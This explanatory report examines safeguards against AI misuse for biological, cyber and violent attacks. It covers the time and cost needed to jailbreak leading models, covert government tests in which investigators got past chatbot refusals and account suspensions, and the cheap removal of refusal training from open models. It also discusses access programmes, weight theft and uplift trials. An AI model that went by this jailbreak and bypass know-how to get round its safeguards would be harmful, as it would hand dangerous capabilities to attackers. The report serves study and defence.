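2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent.
4. AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unrestricted model, and just spend more time getting round the safeguards.
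6. They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The model calculates expected damage, so it matters little whether attempts are independent. Dependence between attempts changes the chance of at least one success but not the expected number of successes.

Assuming a fixed number of attempts could make the safeguards look less useful than they are. If the safeguards also deterred half of the attackers in the example, the risk would fall by 80 percent instead of 59. The fourth assumption can cause the opposite error, because it ignores the possibility that AI makes a successful attack more deadly.

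The fifth assumption is probably the weakest. If dangerous questions take a long time to get answered, attackers will ask fewer of them. They could look up the easier material elsewhere and use the jailbreak only for the answers they most need. Suppose half of the two months in the example was spent on answers the attacker could do without. Skipping them would leave the three-month attackers with two months of assisted work and the twelve-month attackers with eleven. The average chance of success would be about 0.38 percent instead of 0.26 percent, and the interdiction rate would be 41 percent.

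A developer could allow for this by measuring how long it takes to get only the most useful answers. That would be hard for attacks in which one or two answers provide most of the help. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is difficult to justify for such attacks, and they leave attacks that take only a few days as an open problem.

### How long jailbreaks take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

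The UK government's announcement called this a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but the comparison covers only two unnamed systems and the category of misuse that companies defend against most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the Institute's Xander Davies, safeguards took about five hours to break for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The talk also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

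Part of the 40-fold difference in time comes from having to invent a jailbreak. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known technique but had to develop a new one for the second. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to invent something similar. It also cautions that getting a model to comply does not show that a novice could use the answer.

More capable models in a public competition were not much harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in the models' resistance to attacks. The Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

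Results from 2026 do not show another 40-fold increase. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. Six hours may still be an improvement for cyber requests, which have usually had weaker protection than biological ones.

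Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs money for computing more than weeks of work.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for four leading models. It built software that combined known types of attack, then ran several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology.

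Breaking Grok 4.5 across every domain tested cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would probably cost more than $14,000. Some people who count as novices in Clymer and colleagues' model could afford $14,000, but they would also need comparable software. FAR.AI found that expertise greatly increased the number of successful jailbreaks for some models.

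The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the Institute's repeated successes. The Institute's experts could invent new attacks instead of combining known ones, and OpenAI says it had dealt with the jailbreaks they reported.

The difference between models' safeguards may matter more than the strength of the best ones. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If a model that costs $58 to break can give equally useful help, safeguards that cost $14,000 to break on another model add almost no protection against an attacker who knows about both. The stronger safeguards still help if the easier model to break is less capable, or if the attacker gives up before finding it.

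### Do hours matter in a project that takes months?

Seven hours is a little over 1 percent of three months' full-time work. If an attacker had to find a jailbreak only once and could then keep using it, the safeguards would barely reduce the risk.

Patching can greatly increase the total time an attacker loses. Suppose the attacker needs answers on fifty separate days, each new jailbreak takes seven hours to find, and the company patches each one within a day. The attacker then loses 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks, which is close to the two months in the worked example. If the company takes a month to patch each jailbreak, an attacker working for a year loses only 84 hours, or about two working weeks.

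Both totals are rough. The second jailbreak may be a small variation on the first and take much less than seven hours, while a novice may never find even one. Bans and mistakes in the answers would add time. But the calculation shows why a company's speed in finding and fixing jailbreaks can matter as much as the difficulty of finding the first.

Once someone shares a jailbreak, other attackers don't have to find it themselves. If it always worked, safeguards that had delayed thousands of people would fail for all of them at once, and the average risk in the worked example would return to 0.64 percent.

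Sharing has a disadvantage for attackers too, because the company can find a public jailbreak as easily as they can. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for longer, but has to do all the work of finding it. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues tries to take advantage of sharing by watching public sites and paying for reports.

The developer may also have time to respond before the risk becomes serious. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that the developer could not fix. With their example numbers, three months passed before the yearly risk exceeded the developer's limit, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. The developer had promised to act within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

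That simulation assumes that the release does not change the number or timing of attempts. But people who had given up might start again, and others might have done the rest of their preparations while waiting for a jailbreak. Either would shorten the three months. For attackers who need only a day's help, even a one-month response would be much too slow.

### Covert tests and real plots

Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who had earlier got radioactive material past US border inspectors, tested four widely used chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced information in less than 12 hours that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. The investigators triggered safeguards in every case, including refusals and account suspensions, but got round them. GAO used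 experts and other evidence to check that the plans were feasible.

Four successes in four tests suggest that a determined user can often get help with conventional attacks in less than a day, but four tests are too few to calculate a failure rate for the safeguards. Even if safeguards stopped half of such efforts, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. None of the four plans involved a biological or nuclear weapon, so the tests provide little evidence about the filters companies have built specifically for those weapons.

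GAO thought the danger was that chatbots could assemble existing information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the models reduced the time needed for planning by far more than the safeguards increased it. Someone would still have to obtain what the plan called for and carry it out without getting caught.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, an October 2026 analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), examines twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots. It counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The analysis focuses on preparation for attacks, not propaganda. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

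These cases show that people planning attacks do turn to chatbots, but they can't show how many others gave up after a refusal. Those people would probably never come to the attention of the police or researchers. Using a chatbot also doesn't prove that it helped, because a plotter might have got the same answer from a search engine. Only uplift studies can measure the difference.

### Which attackers refusals stop

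A refusal is most likely to stop someone who asks on impulse and doesn't look further, but even this depends on which chatbot they use. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports on tests in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. The ten chatbots tested helped three-quarters of the time on average, but Claude and Snapchat's My AI persistently refused. Most of the chatbots seldom refused, so they were a poor test of what refusals could achieve.

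Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, ran a larger test using more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist activity. According to DW, 27 models gave "genuinely usable" information in response to 32 percent of them. A single request would usually produce nothing useful, but someone who kept trying different questions or models would be much more likely to succeed.

Refusals and filters also have a good chance of stopping a novice who wants to carry out a biological attack but will spend only a few weeks trying. Such a person would probably need many answers on the subject where companies' safeguards are strongest, and would be less able than an expert to invent a jailbreak. This assumes that no shared jailbreak works at the time and that no equally capable model has weaker safeguards. A more patient novice might only be delayed.

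Organised groups are harder to stop because they can divide the work. If getting round the safeguards takes 350 hours, one member can do it and pass the results to everyone else. Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, say the group began using AI years ago (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Juelich's study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction, according to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*. ICCT says the same research found that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI and easily get round chatbots' safeguards.

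These accounts come from former members themselves and mostly concern conventional fighting. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich as saying that some members described earlier interest in mass-casualty weapons, but that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". The members who evaded safeguards may have met only the weaker protections that cover requests about conventional fighting, not the filters for biological weapons.

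Getting an answer from AI also did not make the task easy. One faction used AI to work out how its fighters could jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump.

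## Restricting who can use a dangerous model

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an epidemic may ask a model the same question. If a company filters questions only by their content, it has to answer both people or refuse both. Access controls let it answer only the researcher, provided it can tell the two apart.

### From account limits to no release

Account limits are the mildest restriction. A company can cap how much each account uses, keep some features for paying customers, or close the accounts of people who break its rules. These limits stop people who won't bother to open a second account, along with some honest users who can't afford a subscription. Organised groups can get round them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities, a practice called distillation.

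Identity checks make a ban harder to escape and give investigators a name. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals fuller use of its Claude models, requires individuals to show a passport or other government photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and use a physical security key to sign in. These checks may deter attackers who fear exposure, but not someone with genuine ID and a clean record who doesn't expect to be caught.

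Access restrictions also shut out people without the right documents, and some who have them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI repeatedly rejected them, even though the identity check had succeeded. OpenAI has apologised for a separate error that disrupted some members' access, and told some of them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

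A company can also release a model to the public but limit its most dangerous abilities to people who have shown a professional need. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, sends biology research and several kinds of security work to weaker models, while approved users of Mythos face fewer restrictions. Requiring a professional need stops attackers who can't pass as professionals, but it excludes amateurs and new businesses. A small testing firm without an established credential, for example, must be at least a year old and have two certified testers to get Anthropic's middle tier of cyber access.

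Both versions use the same model, so a jailbreak that defeated Fable's filters would give an attacker much of the capability that the approval process restricts. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards.

A company can also give people a model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, but the customer can't ask it to write an attack. This helps defenders who would never pass the vetting. A list of flaws in widely used software would still be useful to an attacker, so the company has to make sure customers scan only their own code.

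Releasing a model only to selected organisations is stricter still. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, and in June it announced about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). An outside attacker then has to recruit an insider or steal a login. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so even the expanded programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to verify many more people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that, under either approach, AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

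The strictest control is not to release the model. In 2026 OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Withholding a model denies access to all outside users, including defenders, but it doesn't prevent someone from stealing the model or a rival company from building something similar.

### Who gets approved

The table compares the cyber programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI with Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which offers a version of Gemini built for security work.

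| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of security work, staff background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Review with the US government, at most 25 users |
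| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and security key for individuals, case-by-case approval |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | Organisations, with priority for defenders such as governments and healthcare providers | Background check on the organisation, internal security teams only |

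Of OpenAI's two approval tiers, Blue and the stricter Red, only Red made a large difference to what a user could get. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, in testing, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of requests for advanced cyber work and the Blue version answered 2 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, answered 95 percent. An attacker who got into the Blue tier would have gained almost nothing for this kind of work. An honest independent researcher would have gained just as little, because individuals can't apply for Red. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue members face the same safeguards as the public.

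Biology programmes are mostly for organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Applicants must also guard against misuse by insiders, name someone to oversee access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised biology model, only to approved customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic developed its biology programme with the US government, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind built more than 15 biosecurity partnerships in a year and is expanding access for trusted partners.

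Scientists outside these programmes still face standard safeguards, which OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. Companies can reduce this friction without vetting anyone by making their filters more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut by about 85 percent the number of times a biology question sent users to a weaker model.

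Even accurate vetting turns away many more honest people than attackers. If 10,000 researchers and ten attackers apply, a company that rejects 5 percent of the researchers and 90 percent of the attackers turns away 500 researchers and nine attackers. Rejected attackers may also try again. Anthropic, for example, lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Checking new applications against old ones would make repeated attempts less useful.

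Approving more people also creates more potential insiders. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of misusing the model or losing their login to someone who does. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 5 percent with 20 organisations of 25 users each, and 78 percent with 200 organisations of 75 users each. Many cases would do little harm, because the company can close the account once it notices.

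The companies' published results concern what approved users can do. The share of impostors who get approved would be a better measure of the vetting. A company could estimate that share by having testers apply with false credentials, much as GAO's investigators tested border inspections.

### How much time closed models buy

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, because people run it on their own machines, where there is no account to close and no record for investigators. Refusal training is also cheap to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

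Closed models are different because their developers can cut off access. In 2026 the US government ordered all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, and Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval.

Developers can make an open model safer before release by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models resisted extensive later training on biological threats, but could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

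Restricting access to a closed model delays attackers at most until an equally capable open model is released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report estimated that the gap was less than a year.

Both estimates are of general ability, and there is less evidence about dangerous capabilities. In August 2025 OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to score as high as possible on tests of dangerous biology and cyber skills. It still did worse than o3, a closed model released less than four months earlier, though it may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. That suggests a gap of at least a few months in biology at the time.

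In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models with cyber capabilities like Mythos Preview's within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That would be a lead of 8 to 14 months from April, when the first partners got access. But Anthropic had an interest in the answer, and at least one rival was quicker. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests within months, although OpenAI kept the model's weights private.

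Attackers may not have to wait for the gap to close if they can jailbreak the closed model or find a rival with weaker safeguards. But strict access controls could also lengthen the gap, because developers of open models can use distillation to catch up, and that requires access to the closed model's answers.

If the yearly risk is constant and a defence is due in five years, a three-month delay would remove about 5 percent of the risk before then, and a one-year delay would remove about 20 percent.

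### Stolen weights

Theft can eliminate the gap overnight. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal a company's model weights and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Few terrorist groups could carry out a difficult theft or afford the computers to run a very large model. Terrorists would be more likely to benefit if a government, a criminal gang or a dissatisfied employee stole the weights and sold or published them.

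Approved users have leaked weights before. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. The cyber and biology programmes avoid this risk by letting users query a model without giving them its weights.

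Unlike stolen uranium, copied model weights don't go missing, so the company may never notice the theft. The thief can also make as many further copies as they like.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single success could be disastrous. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

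Toner's argument rests on two trends in cost. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can follow the leading developers by watching a small number of huge computing centres. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A limit on one fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, would therefore have to cover more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

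Toner would treat the gap between leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to stockpile protective equipment, develop treatments that work against many viruses, or help power companies improve their security. She supports delaying open releases by months or years to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also give defenders more time. If researchers see a capability coming a year before the first model has it, and open models follow six months after that, defenders have eighteen months to prepare instead of six.

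Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting AI systems gets harder as more companies develop them, and that restrictions block good uses as well as bad ones. They use "adaptation" to mean reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Their framework covers measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. In an epidemic, for example, masks would be a defence and treatment would be a remedy. These measures also help against an attacker who doesn't use AI.

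Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track advanced chips, keep dangerous models' weights secure, and require safeguards against misuse. Supporters of stricter limits can reply that some defences take longer than any likely buffer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Supporters can also point out that a company can't take back weights it published too soon, whereas it can still release a model it held back too long.

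Both replies are good reasons to delay release, particularly for biology, but they don't show that anyone could enforce a permanent limit. Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, especially if rapid progress in AI brings several threats at once. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation mean a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

The first partners in Anthropic's cyber programme used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws in about two months. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. If software maintainers could repair 500 a month, 10,000 flaws would take 20 months, longer than Anthropic expected its lead to last. Defenders would then benefit more from faster repairs than from finding more flaws.

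### Is AI capability a chokepoint?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. But enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. A model's weights are a file, and several companies can produce similar models. OpenAI thinks that the most advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long. Restricting a leading model can at best hinder misuse temporarily, and only while every model of similar ability is about as hard to get or misuse.

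How much an attacker needs the model depends on the kind of attack. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For that kind of cyberattack, restricting the model keeps an unskilled attacker from getting most of what they lack.

A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which Aum Shinrikyo failed to master despite years of work and plenty of money. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the central tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

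Restricting access to models is still useful despite these physical barriers. Suppose a plot has five steps, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and a model raises the chance at two of them to 60 percent. The plot's overall chance of success rises from 0.03 to 0.29 percent. Keeping the model from the attackers would therefore prevent almost nine-tenths of the expected successes, even though the model doesn't help with the other three steps. The restriction loses this benefit once an open model with the same ability appears, but the attackers still have to obtain the materials and learn to use them.

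## Screening models, users and orders for dangerous uplift

Before a company can decide who should have access to a model, it has to find out how much the model would help an attacker. It can test for this uplift before release, and after release it can scan users' conversations for signs that someone is planning an attack. Neither check affects an attacker who uses another company's model or no model at all. But someone who wants a virus that no longer circulates may have to buy its DNA, and the companies that make DNA to order can screen each order.

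Any of these checks can flag something harmless (a *false positive*), as when a filter blocks a student's homework question, or miss a danger (a *false negative*), as when testers conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Stricter rules usually produce more false positives and fewer false negatives. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give an attacker significant uplift. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

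### Why most alerts about a rare crime are false

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and ten of them are planning a biological attack. A program that scans conversations flags 90 percent of the attackers and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It flags nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in a thousand identifies an attacker.

In general, let b be the share of users who are attackers (the *base rate*), s the share of attackers whom the program flags, and f the share of other users whom it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are true is

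bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When attackers are very rare, most alerts are false unless f is smaller than bs. In the example, the program would have to flag fewer than one innocent user in 11 million for most of its alerts to be true. Improving s hardly helps, because a program that caught all ten attackers would still produce about 1,000 false alerts for each true one.

Companies can avoid this problem by checking in stages, since the second check covers only the people flagged by the first. In the table, each check flags 90 percent of the attackers who reach it. The second check clears 99 percent of the innocent people who reach it, and the third clears 95 percent.

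| Stage | Attackers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Review of the whole account | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |
| Investigation using outside records | 7.3 | 5 | 59% |

After all three checks, the company has missed more than a quarter of the attackers, but most of its remaining suspects are guilty. The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but an attacker who poses convincingly as a vaccine researcher could pass all three.

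The acceptable number of false alerts depends on how the company responds to them. If it only sends those 10,000 people to a weaker model, each gets a worse answer. If it reports them all to the police and each report takes ten hours to investigate, the work would occupy more than fifty investigators for a year.

### The Active Site trial

Uplift tests can also produce false negatives, especially when few people succeed with or without AI. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from a trial Active Site ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the making of a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

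The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

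The AI group did better on some smaller measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a small disadvantage to a large benefit.

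Only nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even a modest benefit could matter if an attack has many steps. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would raise the overall chance of success more than fivefold. The trial is some evidence against such a large effect, since the AI group completed the core tasks no more often.

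The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and a novice may not recognise the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although those who did were no more successful at growing cells. People with more practice might get more out of the same models. But the participants had a working laboratory and a store of materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

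### What a trial of 2025 models can show now

The trial's success rates were lower than forecasters and experts had predicted, especially for the group with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the predicted success rates were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

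The trial's success rate without AI will stay useful longer than its estimate of uplift, because it doesn't depend on which models exist. The uplift estimate applies to models from mid-2025, and companies released four more leading models while the trial was running. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says that the baseline without AI had previously been a major point of disagreement. If a new trial with similar tasks found that 22 percent of novices succeeded with AI, researchers would now know that this was unusually high.

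METR's article proposes running such trials about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but staff were harder to find than money because it needed four people's full attention for more than a year. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than they thought. They can do this for a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. METR also warns that filters take months to build, so companies need to develop them before a trial shows that they are necessary.

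Later evidence suggests that models now help more with some kinds of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes a study in which novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks entirely on computers. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This effect is much larger than the one Active Site found, but the study didn't test laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive for weeks.

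In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a small trial of its own model, Beam, in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the trial tested whether Beam helped them more than an existing model, Kimi K3. That is a sensible test for a release decision, because releasing a model adds little risk if an equally helpful one is already available. But Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because the sample was small and one participant's result was far from the others.

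Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to turn away customers.

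These findings are compatible. Models from 2025 gave novices little detectable help in completing a long laboratory project, but newer models know more and may be better at guiding people. Active Site's result is therefore a poor reason to relax the safeguards on a model released in late 2026.

### What Anthropic found in its users' conversations

Companies that scan conversations can see what people try to do with their models outside a trial. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of biological research that the company considered potentially dangerous. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

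In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. It banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' models.

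Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu in mammals. Filters on the stronger models restricted this person to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave only limited help. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of smallpox. The filter did not stop it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker. The last two cases involved toxins. The filters let most of that work through by design, because they cover known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not every compound that might become a medicine or a poison.

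These cases show the base-rate problem Anthropic faces when it screens users. Even when it looked only at activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, most of the roughly 35 research projects it found over 30 days were ordinary civilian science. Its staff often could not tell what a project was for, even with the full conversations. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that a model's most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for approved users. Outsiders can't check its judgements, because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

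### Blocking a user or reporting one

Someone banned from one company's model can still use another, or attack without one. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for possible links to violence, and the company banned the user without telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the same person allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. A shooting does not require a chatbot's help, so the ban could have done little to prevent it. A report to the police might have done more, but only if they had found grounds to act. We can't tell how strong a warning the flagged account was without knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

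OpenAI also banned users who asked about biological weapons. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons or biological weapons (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026). Most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the conversations reportedly judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI did not notify the authorities about these users, and told the Journal that it notifies them when it finds a credible real-world danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer and lowered the rating in the autumn.

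The number of false alerts is a weaker excuse here than in the example of 10,000, because trained staff could review a few hundred cases and pass on the most worrying. Most of these users were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, but even a handful of serious ones would justify the reviews.

A case in Sydney shows both the potential benefit and the potential harm of reporting users' conversations. On 18 October 2026, Australian police arrested a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude that he planned to shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that Interpol had flagged the conversations, but not how Interpol learned of them. Prosecutors said that releasing him could be catastrophic. His lawyer called the messages an outburst caused by stress after he had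 tried to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection. A court kept him in custody for a mental health assessment. Police may have prevented a massacre, or they may have jailed a man for something he typed in anger, although threats can be a crime even when the person doesn't mean them.

Suppose a company correctly identifies ten attackers. If it bans all ten and eight find equally good help elsewhere, it has stopped two. If it reports them instead and the police stop half, it has stopped five. Doing both would stop six, because one of the five the police missed would not find equally good help elsewhere. Reporting also works against people who never needed the model.

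A ban may also interfere with an investigation, as freezing a bank account can. A company could instead leave the user's account open and keep refusing dangerous requests while it waits for the police.

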